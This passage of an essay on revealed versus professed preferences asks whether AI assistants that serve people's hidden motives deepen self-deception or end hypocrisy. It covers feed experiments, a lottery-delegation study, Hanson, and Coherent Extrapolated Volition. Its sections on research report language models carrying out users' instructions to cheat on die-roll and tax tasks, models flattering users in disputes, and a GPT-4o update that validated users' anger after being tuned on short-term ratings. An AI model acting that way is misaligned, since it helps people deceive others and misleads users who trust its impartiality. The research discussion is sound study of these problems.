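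She describes three mechanisms. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so systems learn mostly from the reactions. People's clicks then determine what they see, which determines what they can click on next. When millions of people use the same system, small effects can add up to large ones that nobody intended, such as political hostility.

To illustrate the second mechanism, Lerman cites MusicLab, an experiment in which people listened to songs by unknown artists and could download them. When the researchers ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few songs got most of the later downloads. The songs that did well varied widely between otherwise identical runs, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its success. People's free choices reflected the order of the list as well as their tastes.

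This is a problem for revealed preference because the system that learns from a person's choices also selects the options. A user who clicks on the least dull of ten angry posts has shown only that she prefers it to the other nine. Similarly, the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok could choose only whether to leave it themselves.

Lerman's paper offers a framework but no new data. She blames the same mechanisms for depression and eating disorders among teenagers, though she acknowledges that researchers disagree about how much harm social media causes. She is more convincing when she argues that a platform can't fix a bad objective by predicting more accurately. In the video example, a platform that estimated *p* and *q* perfectly but still maximised viewing would do the most damage.

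But she goes too far if she means that more data about behaviour can't help. More clicks of the same kind probably won't, but people also make choices that take some thought, such as following accounts, reposting what they approve of, skipping songs they would half enjoy and setting limits on their phones. A platform that gave these choices more weight would still be learning from behaviour, and it would probably get closer to what its users endorse.

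### Thirteen pairs of lotteries

The experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* seems to point the other way, because choices did better than statements. In it, 267 US adults first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Some pairs offered a choice between a sure sum and an 80 per cent chance of a larger one. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions.

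The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, the 13 choices she had made, and gave another copy her instructions. Her bonus could depend on what either AI chose for her, so she had good reason to write useful instructions. Finally, she chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would score both AIs against her answers.

The AI that had seen her choices correctly predicted 74 per cent of the new ones on average, and the AI that had read her instructions predicted 71 per cent. An AI that knew nothing about her got 65 per cent right, so her choices added nine percentage points and her instructions added six. As few as two past choices worked as well as the instructions, provided they weren't very easy ones.

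Results varied widely between people. The AI that learned from choices did better for 46 per cent of participants, the AI that learned from instructions did better for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. Participants also said which AI they would rather have act for them. Among those for whom one AI did better, 56 per cent picked that AI, which is not clearly better than chance.

A written description can capture what a person's choices reveal. When the researchers had Claude write instructions based on a participant's 13 choices, an AI that read those instructions predicted 73 per cent of the new choices. Claude's instructions averaged about 1,500 characters, compared with about 240 for the participants' own. Participants used words like "highest" and "chance" much more than Claude did, and Claude more often wrote about "expected value". But because Claude was working from choices,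 its success doesn't show that people could have produced such a description by thinking about what they wanted.

### Choosing the yardstick

The lottery experiment and the experiments on feeds measured success differently, so their results are not directly comparable. In the lottery experiment, an AI was right if it predicted what a person would choose next, whereas Khambatta and colleagues also asked people whether they were better off for having read an article. With the same articles and readers, the program that aimed at actual wants did better when judged by clicks, but the other program did better when judged by whether readers felt better off.

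Predicting the next choice is a sensible test for lotteries, where we have little reason to think that people will regret what they choose, but it can still go wrong. An AI trained on Leonard Savage's first answers would have learned what he later called a mistake. If he had repeated it in the next round, the researchers would have marked that AI correct, and marked an AI trained on his theory wrong for giving the answer he endorsed.

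The experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* included questions designed to bring out patterns like Savage's. Among the quarter of participants who showed none, the AI given instructions and the AI given past choices did about equally well. Each additional instance of such a pattern lowered the first AI's score by about four percentage points and the second's by less than three. The paper suggests that people who show these patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. That may be true of many of them, but others may have written down a rule they believed in and then broken it, as people did in the experiment that let them revise their lottery choices. The researchers could find out by showing participants the questions on which their instructions and their choices disagreed, and asking which answer they stood by.

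The lottery choices also involve less temptation than the drinker's. A person comparing two lotteries can see the odds and craves neither option. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, moreishness is close to zero, and her reflective part makes the choice. The researchers who tested the lotteries left present bias, the pull of immediate pleasure, for later work. Their result doesn't show whether the drinker's past orders would be a better guide than his instructions, except for predicting his next order.

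The experiments also asked for different kinds of statement. Milli and colleagues' participants said yes or no to a tweet they had just read, and Khambatta and colleagues' participants rated particular articles. The lottery players had to come up with a general rule for cases they hadn't seen. Most of us can tell whether we like a song far more easily than we can describe our taste in music. So even if people are bad at describing their preferences in general, a developer may still learn from asking them about a particular item.

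One experiment could separate these factors. People would choose between lotteries at midday and between videos late at night. One AI would learn from their choices, another from written instructions, and a third from their reactions to particular examples. The researchers would score all three against what people chose next and what they endorsed a week later. If the two-system model is right, the AI that learned from choices should score well on both measures for the lotteries, but only on predicting the next choice for the videos.

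Predictions are easy to check, and people can't improve the score by flattering themselves, but an AI that aims only to predict people's choices will repeat their mistakes. Endorsement is closer to what most people would want from a helper, but it depends on who is asked and when. At breakfast, the drinker may condemn the whiskey partly because he has a headache. Someone who says that an article on pensions was time well spent may be reporting a benefit or describing the sort of person she would like to be.

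AI systems already differ in how they settle such conflicts. The lottery researchers also gave an AI both a person's choices and her instructions, then looked at the roughly one quarter of questions where the two had led to different predictions. Claude followed the instructions in 67 per cent of these cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49 per cent. The researchers suspect that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but they didn't test this. If the difference carried over from lotteries to groceries, a man whose instructions rule out whiskey but whose past orders are full of it might get a bottle from one assistant and not from the other, even though he had given both the same information.

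## Does an AI that serves hidden motives deepen self-deception or remove hypocrisy?

The assistant that brings the drinker his whiskey also affects whether he can go on believing that he wants to stop. He may drop the pretence, if it was one, because he can now have what he wants without a struggle. Or he may find the pretence easier to keep up, because he no longer has to walk to the shop and buy the bottle in front of his neighbours.

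### If nobody had to pretend

Long before AI assistants existed, Hanson wondered whether hypocrisy could end. In Hanson's *Re: Why Does Self-Discovery Require a Journey?* (2003), a July exchange on the Extropians mailing list, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, argued about whether to take people's word for what they want. Yudkowsky thought most people would name altruism as the most important part of themselves, and he saw no reason for a friend to contradict them. He accepted the folk picture of people torn between high moral aspirations and inner demons. Hanson replied that another folk picture is also about right, in which most people care much more about appearing moral than about being moral. When Yudkowsky pointed out that people have died saving children they weren't related to, Hanson said this is rare, and rarer still among people who know that they will die and that nobody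 will admire them for it.

Three days later, in *The End of Hypocrisy?* (2003), Hanson asked how far people or their descendants might reduce their hypocrisy, whether they would do it by changing their actions or their ideals, and whether the result would be good. He doubted all three methods he considered. Preaching has been tried for a long time, yet self-deception seems to persist. Even the people who best understand how evolution made us deceive ourselves didn't strike him as less hypocritical. Making everyone's conduct more visible might help, but on some issues social pressure could increase hypocrisy. He also noted that a single vote has almost no consequences for the voter except for how she sees herself, so people tend to vote for their ideals. A democracy that dictated more of people's behaviour, which Hanson called "totalitarian democracy", might therefore bring that behaviour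 closer to the ideals they share.

An AI that served the motives people act on would make the pretence unnecessary. Hanson's post doesn't mention AI or make this argument, but his later Overcoming Bias post, *Toward Honest Ideals*, supplies much of it. He says people probably favour their ideals more when they are talking rather than acting, when acting on them requires little sacrifice, when it serves their ordinary goals anyway, and when others can see, remember and reward it. Hanson thinks this pattern is too orderly to result from distraction or a weak will, and he again compares professed ideals to a company's public relations.

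Some of the pattern would also fit a sincere person with a weak will, who would find acts that require little sacrifice easier than those that require a lot. The better evidence for Hanson's view is that people behave differently when others are watching.

The strongest argument that an AI serving hidden motives would remove hypocrisy is that hypocrites find pretending a heavy burden and would be glad to stop. Suppose a man insists on one more scan for his dying mother because he wants to show that he hasn't abandoned her. An assistant that understood his motive could suggest that he spend the money on visiting her every weekend, which would show it better and spare her the scan. Similarly, a student who wants only a certificate spends three years pretending to be interested in her lectures. She could stop pretending if an AI found her the quickest honest way to qualify for the job she wants.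 People may also admit things to a machine that they would never tell a neighbour. As more people got what they wanted directly, and saw others do the same, they would have less to gain by claiming nobler motives.

Hanson acknowledged that other people may like us less if we admit to our motives, so he suggested looking for ideals that people can profess without hiding what they get out of them. For example, he might say that honesty is his highest ideal and that he hopes to impress others by holding to it fairly well, but that he probably won't be honest when it impresses nobody. He might also give up any claim to maximise human welfare and ask for respect as an economist who consistently suggests efficient deals.

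Hanson's own theory raises a further difficulty. Whiskey tastes the same whether or not the drinker apologises for it, so an AI can give him the drink and he can drop the apology. But a donor who secretly wants applause for her generosity needs her audience to believe in the generosity, so an AI can't get her that applause while she admits she is after it. Hanson thinks people act mostly to impress others, and with motives of that kind, the pretence is often part of what they want.

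### Help without a witness

*An immediate danger from AI*, a professor's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a concern about students who have AI do their coursework. Professors assign coursework to make students think about the material, and handing it to a machine defeats that purpose. Many people, perhaps most, would apparently rather have an instant fake credential and spend their time on something else. This is awkward for someone who believes it is good for people both to get what they want and to develop into better people, because those beliefs conflict when people don't want to develop.

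The essay also offers a kinder explanation. Most students may value education but feel that they can't risk their careers on it while their classmates cheat, or they may be giving in to temptation. The professor finds these possibilities hard to tell apart because nobody can observe a student's true values directly. But students who were giving in to temptation might feel guilty, and they might agree to changes that remove the temptation.

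The essay focuses more on what people want than on what they believe about themselves, but it describes the change that the amplification thesis depends on. A student who wanted to avoid writing an assignment used to have to find someone to write it, pay him and trust him to keep quiet. Many students must have decided it was less trouble to write it themselves, and learned something by doing so. A chatbot costs little, and using one involves nobody else who could expose her. It also lets her cheat gradually. She asks for an outline, then a better opening paragraph, then a draft of the difficult part, so she never reaches a point where she has to think of herself as a cheat, and she may even finish the course believing that she loves the subject.

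The strongest version of the amplification thesis is that people stayed close to their ideals largely because straying was inconvenient and others were watching, and that conviction mattered less than they liked to think. If an AI removes the inconvenience and the scrutiny, people's conduct will drift from their ideals, but they will keep professing the same ideals because doing so is no harder than before.

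The thesis applies to a student who cheats with AI, would vote against bringing back supervised exams, and still describes herself as someone who came to university to learn. Other students who cheat are not deceiving themselves. One may know that she is deceiving her professor. Another may cheat because everyone else does and would be relieved if the university brought back supervised exams, much as the students in the TikTok experiment would have paid for everyone to leave the platform together.

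### Three ways to book a trip

Whether an AI has either effect probably depends on what it tells the person it serves. It could act on her hidden motive and say nothing, act on the motive and tell her, or only point out that her conduct doesn't match her ideal. The numbers from the earlier example of an excuse can illustrate the difference, though nobody has measured them.

Suppose the environmentalist has to attend a conference in another country. Flying would save her a day, which is worth 4 to her. As before, her self-image is worth 8 if she does the right thing, 2 if she doesn't and has no excuse, and 6 on average if she two-thirds believes an excuse.

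| What she does | Time saved | Self-image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the train | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Flies, with no excuse | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Flies, with an excuse she two-thirds believes | 4 | 6 | 10 |

If she has to choose the flight herself, with no excuse, she takes the train. Suppose she instead asks an assistant for "a sensible way to get there". It has records of her fuel bills and her fondness for next-day delivery, and it silently books a flight. She can tell herself that the software must have weighed everything. If she two-thirds believes that, she keeps the booking, because 10 is more than 8. She flies when she otherwise wouldn't, and she has no reason to change what she says about the planet.

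A second assistant books the same flight and adds a note saying it chose the flight because she usually prefers speed to lower emissions. She no longer has an excuse. Keeping the booking would leave her with 6, so she cancels it and takes the train.

She could also respond to the note by giving up the ideal. Suppose she decides to describe herself as someone who flies when it suits her and votes for a fuel tax. Call the value of that more modest self-image *E*. Flying is then worth 4 + *E*, which beats the train if *E* is more than 4. This calculation represents Hanson's search for honest ideals. The note ends the hypocrisy either way, but whether she improves her conduct or lowers her ideal depends on how well she can think of herself after telling the truth.

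While the silent assistant is available, however, the alternative to the honest ideal is an excused flight worth 10, so *E* has to be more than 6 for her to choose the ideal. If *E* is 5, she would give up the pretence with the second assistant but keep it with the first. In this example, silent service makes flying easier and honesty less attractive.

An assistant that only points out the gap leaves her to make the booking. Suppose she plans to fly because of an excuse of her own, such as a tight schedule, and thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the excuse is true. The assistant tells her that the train would get her there in time. If this lowers her belief in the excuse to one half, she still flies, because with these numbers an excuse is enough unless her belief in it falls below one third. Preaching could have such a poor record partly because people can find it somewhat convincing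 and still not change what they do. She can also switch the messages off. Many people similarly left the stranger's payment hidden when they could have revealed it with a free click.

The example treats her belief in the excuse as fixed, but that belief may weaken as people learn how assistants work. Once everybody knows that an assistant copies its owner's habits, "my assistant booked it" starts to sound like a confession. Her friends could realize this fairly soon, but she may take longer because she has a reason not to think about it.

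### Cheating by dial

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people behave when a machine can lie for them. In the first, 597 people each saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point that they or a machine reported. An honest person would earn about 35 cents on average, and someone who always claimed a six would earn 60.

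Some participants reported their own rolls. Others wrote rules telling a machine which number to report for each roll. A third group trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports: one honest, one sometimes inflated and one always six. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
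|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for a machine | about 75% |
| Chose examples to train a machine | about 50% |
| Set the dial | about 15% |

These differences are very large. A person who picked a middle setting on the dial may not have had a specific lie in mind, so she is a little hard to compare with someone who saw a two and typed a five. But the main results held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial.

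In a second experiment with 801 people, those who had a machine could choose to report for themselves instead. About half used the machine with each of the three methods, although the researchers had expected more people to use it when it offered a better excuse. Those who used it were about as dishonest as before. So people took advantage of an excuse that came with the machine, but they didn't seem to choose the machine to get one.

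An excuse can't explain the whole pattern. Someone who writes "if I roll a two, report a six" has told the machine exactly how to lie, yet people who wrote rules were about 20 percentage points less honest than people who reported for themselves, which Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected. Perhaps people feel that a lie is less their own when a machine delivers it, even if they wrote the rule.

The experiments strongly support one half of the amplification thesis, that when a machine lets people leave the details vague, they do more of what they wouldn't do openly. They give much less support to the other half, that people continue to think well of themselves. Participants were asked about their moral emotions afterwards, and their answers showed no clear pattern. The stakes were also tiny, and a person can cheat for 25 cents without having a view about their own honesty.

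A small addition to the experiment would test the effect of disclosure. After participants set the dial to profit, the screen could display a message that the machine would report a six when they had rolled a two, with a button to confirm the setting. If vagueness made the lie acceptable, many people should turn the dial back. Those who confirmed could then rate how much honesty matters in a task like this. If they rated it lower than people who never saw the message, disclosure would have lowered their ideal without changing their conduct.

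Most people give a chatbot instructions in words, so Köbis and colleagues also asked 390 people to write instructions for reporting their die rolls. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. This was close to the rate among people who had written explicit rules, and there was no good evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. The dial therefore probably overstates how much cheating people will request from a chatbot. But people can also be vague in words, and a request for "a sensible way to get there" is about as vague as a dial.

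The larger difference was in how often people and models followed the instructions. The researchers passed the instructions to 975 people and to several language models. They also ran a version in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35 per cent tax on it would go to the Red Cross. In the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task.

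This supports what the amplification thesis says about scrutiny. A person who needs someone else's help to cheat has to find someone willing, and people often refuse. Köbis and colleagues found that adding a message to the models' instructions reduced the cheating. A flat ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's own instructions, worked better than a general reminder about fairness. The four models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would refuse. But the results suggest that a developer has to decide in some detail what a model should refuse, whereas a human assistant often refuses without being told to.

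Some of the experimental results do not support the amplification thesis. After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves in future, as did most of those who had cheated. But in a supplementary study, people who could choose an agent after seeing its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and they were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A less honest assistant might therefore attract more customers.

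### Hearing that one was right

An AI can also serve a hidden motive just by agreeing with a person who wants to think well of herself. AI researchers call such excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, on average, 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that the writer behaved badly in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them.

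The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up either to endorse what they had done or not to.

People who got the supportive chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined quarrels, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had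 received support.

Yet people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. So a developer who treated ratings or repeat visits as signs of what users want would end up making the chatbot more flattering.

In the flight example, a chatbot like this would strengthen the excuse. Suppose the environmentalist is only one-quarter confident that her schedule is too tight for the train. Flying would lower her self-image by 6 × ¾ = 4.5, so she takes the train. A few minutes with a sympathetic chatbot raise her confidence to one half and change nothing else. Flying would now lower her self-image by only 3, so she books the flight.

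Cheng and colleagues found another sign of something like self-deception. Participants often described the flattering models as objective, fair or honest, and the flattery had more effect on people who thought their adviser objective. They seem to have wanted an impartial opinion that happened to be favourable, rather than something they recognised as flattery. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't protect them from the flattery, and they could still believe the reply was impartial. The researchers didn't test a label saying that the chatbot had instructions to take the user's side, which would remove that excuse.

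These results call for caution because nobody can check who was right in the real quarrels, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been correct. We know more about the imagined quarrels, but participants had less reason to deceive themselves about those. The researchers also compared support only with criticism, because people tended to take neutral replies as support. We can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure. The experiments also measured people only once, shortly after a single exchange, so they don't show what happens to someone who consults a flatterer every evening for a year.

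Many people consulted such an AI for a few days in 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version flattered users, but according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update.

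This is a company's account of its own mistake, and OpenAI had good reason to present it as a technical slip. But the explanation matches what Cheng and her colleagues found, that people give high ratings to answers that take their side. The outcome also gives some support to the view that open service to a hidden motive doesn't last. The programmer Simon Willison called the affair a big story in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on his link blog (2025), and several journalists had already contacted him about it. Flattery that obvious stops working, and a subtler version might have stayed in place for much longer.

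OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret the advice they were given, but not when they never find out it was bad. A man who never apologised to his brother because a chatbot assured him he had nothing to apologise for may still be satisfied ten years later.

### What a thousand decisions have in common

The same technology can also make a hidden pattern hard to deny. Amazon once trained a hiring algorithm on its past hiring decisions. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues write in *Human bias in algorithm design* that the algorithm revealed a gender bias that nobody had noticed in the individual decisions.

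People can easily miss a hidden motive when each decision has a believable excuse. A manager can say, perhaps correctly, that he turned down one woman because she had too little experience and another because she interviewed badly. Together, the excuses become less believable. If an observer thinks each of ten excuses has an independent two-thirds chance of being the real reason, the chance that all ten are real is (⅔)<sup>10</sup>, or less than 2 per cent. A model trained on thousands of decisions learns the pattern across them without retaining the excuses.

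The thesis that AI removes hypocrisy needs cases in which an assistant summarises what its owner does. If assistants did this routinely, people would find it harder to keep flattering beliefs about themselves. Morewedge and colleagues mention that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. A service could easily show a subscriber that a documentary has been on her list for three years, while she has watched eleven seasons of a dating show.

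But the Amazon case shows a bias, which isn't the same as a hidden motive. The managers may not have wanted to keep women out. Morewedge and his colleagues use the example to illustrate quick, habitual judgements that people don't endorse and may not know about. A lasting gap between an employer's professed fairness and its decisions can exist, and can benefit some of its employees, without anybody having wanted it.

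The algorithm learned to make decisions like the ones in its training data, as silent service does, and it didn't flag their bias. If the company had used it without examining its output, it would have continued the bias and given managers the new excuse that a computer had chosen the candidates. It exposed the bias only because somebody checked. People seem more willing to examine an employer's record than their own. An employer also has critics who will insist on it, while the Netflix subscriber can just delete the documentary from her list.

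### What hypocrisy is good for

Even if an AI could remove hypocrisy, doing so might leave people worse off. In *Our Obsession with Hypocrisy Is Making Things Worse*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth recalls that Sigmund Freud thought civilisation rested on hypocrisy. In a 1915 essay responding to the First World War, Freud argued that society makes people follow rules that don't express their own inclinations, and that anyone who lives this way is objectively a hypocrite, whether or not he knows it. He thought the war showed what people do when some of those rules no longer hold them back.

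Freud's definition is too broad to be much use. Under it, anyone who wants to hit a rude stranger but doesn't is a hypocrite, even though her conduct matches her principles. But he was right that a principle can restrain people who don't much feel like following it. In the flight example, the environmentalist takes the train whenever she has no excuse, because she would lose 6 in self-image by flying. If she gave up the ideal, she would fly every time. She would gain a day on each trip with no loss of self-image, and everyone else would bear the extra emissions. The removal thesis is mostly about what hypocrites would gain by dropping the act, but much of the act's benefit goes to other people.

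Hallsworth also argues that hunting for hypocrisy tends to produce more of it. The accuser thinks she is defending a principle when she is partly enjoying her own superiority, and she sets standards that she can't meet either. During the Covid pandemic, eight in ten people in Britain said they followed the rules all or nearly all of the time, while only one in ten thought that others did. If accusations become constant, people may stop caring about them, and then about the principles too. An AI that points out gaps between a person's ideals and her choices runs the same risk. If it does so several times a day, she will probably learn to ignore it, and she may conclude that nobody lives up to their principles.

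A professed ideal can also change the person who professes it. The people who wrote persuasively about a stranger came to believe more of their own case, and someone who pretends to hold an ideal could come to hold it in the same way. A student who claims to love philosophy to impress her friends may have to read some, and may find that she likes it. But if a chatbot supplies her with clever remarks about Kant, she can keep up the pretense for years without doing the reading that might have made it true.

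People should not always live up to the ideals they profess. Hanson pointed out in his 2003 post that some people's ideals include racial purity or uncompromising revenge on old enemies. Nobody should want an AI to make these people's conduct match their ideals. Hypocrisy has some value when a person's ideal is better than their conduct, but people can misjudge whether their own ideals are better.

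Hallsworth would tolerate the hypocrisy of people who are trying to do better and failing, but would criticize double standards, such as those of politicians who thought Covid restrictions applied only to other people. The drinker deserves patience by that test if he is trying to stop, though Caplan would deny that he is. But even if Caplan is right, the drinker's professed wish to be sober is useful, because it lets his sister keep his bank card overnight and refuse when he asks for it back at eleven. If an AI persuaded him to say frankly that he prefers the whiskey, he would no longer be a hypocrite, and she would have to give him the card.

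## Which view should an AI adopt?

The sister can refuse because the drinker told her in advance what to do if he changed his mind. Few people give an AI such clear instructions. Suppose a woman who brings home £3,000 a month says, and believes, that she ought to give away 10 per cent of it, or £300, but she gives £30. She connects her bank account to an AI assistant and asks it to run her budget. The assistant has two years of bank records and her remarks about charity from earlier conversations, and it has to decide how much to budget for donations.

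| Policy | Donation in the first month | What has to be true for this to serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Follow her conduct | £30 | Her past spending shows what she wants |
| Follow her professed ideal | £300 | She means the figure and accepts what it would displace |
| Follow an idealised version of her | Whatever that version would choose | Only one such version exists, and the assistant can work out what it would choose |
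| Split the difference | £165 | Her habits and her ideal have equal claims on the money |
| Show her the gap and let her decide | £30 until she answers | She is willing to look at the figures and answer candidly |

### Copying the bank statement

The assistant could leave the £30 payment alone and divide the other £270 as she usually does, among restaurants, clothes and taxis. Her records include expenses she would forget to mention, such as car repairs every spring. And if she once thought hard about charity and settled on £30, copying her past spending respects that decision.

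But the assistant may misread why she gives so little. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common way to model imperfect human choice in AI is a rule called Boltzmann rationality:

*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* · E[*U*(*c*)])

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability that a person picks option *c*, E[*U*(*c*)] is how much she expects to value it, and *β* measures how reliably she picks what she values most. If *β* is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Suppose that she gave £300 in one of the last 24 months, after an earthquake, and £30 in the other 23. The rule then implies that

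*β* × (value of giving £30 − value of giving £300) = ln 23 ≈ 3.1.

She may slightly prefer keeping the money and follow that preference carefully, or strongly prefer it and follow it carelessly. Either way, the assistant can't conclude that she would rather give £300, because the rule treats mistakes as random and so always implies that she prefers the option she chooses more often. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes are systematic. If the £30 payment renews itself every month and nobody asks her about it, she can make the same omission 23 times.

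A record of purchases also mixes a person's values with her impulses, her addictions and pressure from others, as *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues. Once an assistant writes £30 into a budget, the figure looks like a plan, though she may never have chosen it.

### Taking her at her word

The assistant could instead send £300 to charity every payday. If she gives little only because she has never got round to changing the payment, this solves her problem at once.

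The donation goes badly if she has never considered what she would give up for it. By the third week she can't pay for her brother's birthday dinner, so she puts it on a credit card. After two months she cancels the donation, and now she associates charity with debt.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues help explain this failure by distinguishing between a response that is good in some particular respect and one that is best all things considered. When companies train chatbots on people's ratings, they usually ask about a particular respect, such as how well a response follows instructions, so a high rating doesn't mean that the response is best overall. Likewise, "I should give a tenth" may be her view of what generosity requires, not of how to divide £3,000 between generosity, rent and her brother.

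People also profess many ideals at once. An assistant that held this woman to everything she says she should do might have her learning Portuguese, swimming before work and phoning her mother every evening.

### What she would want if she knew more

Perhaps the assistant should do what its user would choose if she understood her situation better. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces this idea with an example in which one of two boxes contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, wrongly guessing that the diamond is there. A friend who knows that it is in box B doesn't really help Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even though he has decided on box A.

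The woman may have made a similar mistake. Perhaps she gives little because she believes charities spend most of their money on offices, and the ones she likes don't. Or perhaps she thinks she can't afford £300, but pays £90 a month for subscriptions she no longer uses. If the assistant told her these facts, she would probably agree with its conclusion straight away. Yudkowsky calls this a short distance between a person's decision and her volition. At a medium distance, the conclusion would seem obvious to her only after long education and argument. At a long distance, her present self would find it incomprehensible.

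He also names two ways a volition can be hard to act on. "Spread" means that it is unpredictable, as it might be if a person's volition depends on whether she has children and she hasn't decided. "Muddle" means that it contradicts itself. His example is someone who wouldn't want a banana if you gave him one, but would complain if you didn't.

Yudkowsky meant this as the goal for an extremely powerful AI acting on behalf of humanity. It would do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, says that nearly everyone might agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent that outcome and let people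 choose their own toppings. Arbital warns that the proposal is much too difficult for anyone's first attempt at such an AI.

A budgeting assistant needs only the part about a single person, and one of Yudkowsky's precautions applies well here. He would give people's distant future selves much more power to veto things than to demand them. If the assistant predicts that a better-informed version of the woman would be horrified by an investment scheme, it has good reason to warn her, even if it finds it hard to explain why. But if it predicts that this version would give 14 per cent to a cause she has never heard of, it should leave her money where it is.

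### The people we wished we were

Knowing more and thinking faster are fairly uncontroversial improvements. The clause about "the people we wished we were" is more controversial, because the Cynic thinks people's wishes about themselves are mostly for show.

Yudkowsky defends the clause with another story about Fred, who has decided to kill a man called Steve. Fred says that somebody has to stop Steve from hurting people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Yet Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate anyone. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted Steve dead. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. In general, he wants the AI to serve people's aspiration to be "humane" as well as what they already are.

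A forum post called *CEV* argues that abstract, "far" thinking will dominate this clause. A Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, and we can't tell from their ideologies which of them is rude. But if each designed a perfect world, the others would find it hellish. Hanson thinks people manage their image mostly through far thinking. If he is right, an AI that asks people what they wish they were like may be following the image they want to present to others.

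Somebody replied to the post that the AI should model how a person would react if she really expected certain events, rather than how she would react to hearing a sentence about them. This would remove most far thinking. In the woman's case, the assistant would consider how she would feel about a year of giving £300 a month, going without a second holiday, and receiving a letter from a clinic that her money had kept open. A later commenter was unsure how much weight verbal decisions should get against urges.

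Much also depends on when the AI applies the clause. Suppose the woman adopted the 10 per cent ideal because a colleague she wanted to impress gives that much. If the AI first imagines her as the generous person she wishes she were, and then asks what that person would give, the answer will be 10 per cent, because the ideal is already part of the person it imagined. If it first imagines that she knows where her ideal came from, and only then asks what sort of person she wishes to be, she might choose 3 per cent. Or she might stay at 10, reasoning that mosquito nets work whatever the donor's motive.

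Arbital's account allows for this kind of self-knowledge. In its example, a man wants to outlaw green shoes and thinks his motive is kindness. If he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and change his mind. So the proposal can show that a signal is misleading as well as entrench one. But Arbital also lists greater self-control among the improvements, and acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

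Yudkowsky's example of Fred is an easier case because Fred's ideal is better than his urge. Huckleberry Finn, by contrast, wished he were less soft-hearted about Jim. If an AI granted that wish before teaching Huck about slavery, it would remove the sympathy that kept him from sending the letter that would have turned Jim in.

### Better-informed versions of her may disagree

Even without the clause about wishes, the assistant may find that well-informed versions of the woman want different things. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks how we can compare a religious life with a secular one, or a life in the arts with one in business. Each life would make us a somewhat different person, who had come to value some of what it contained.

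The woman might spend a year at a clinic in Malawi, learn about poverty, and come home thinking that giving 10 per cent is stingy. Or she might spend a year with an aunt who lost her job and her flat, learn about insecurity, and decide that nobody should give away a penny before saving six months' rent. If she eventually does both, her final view may depend on which came first, because the first year shapes how she interprets the second.

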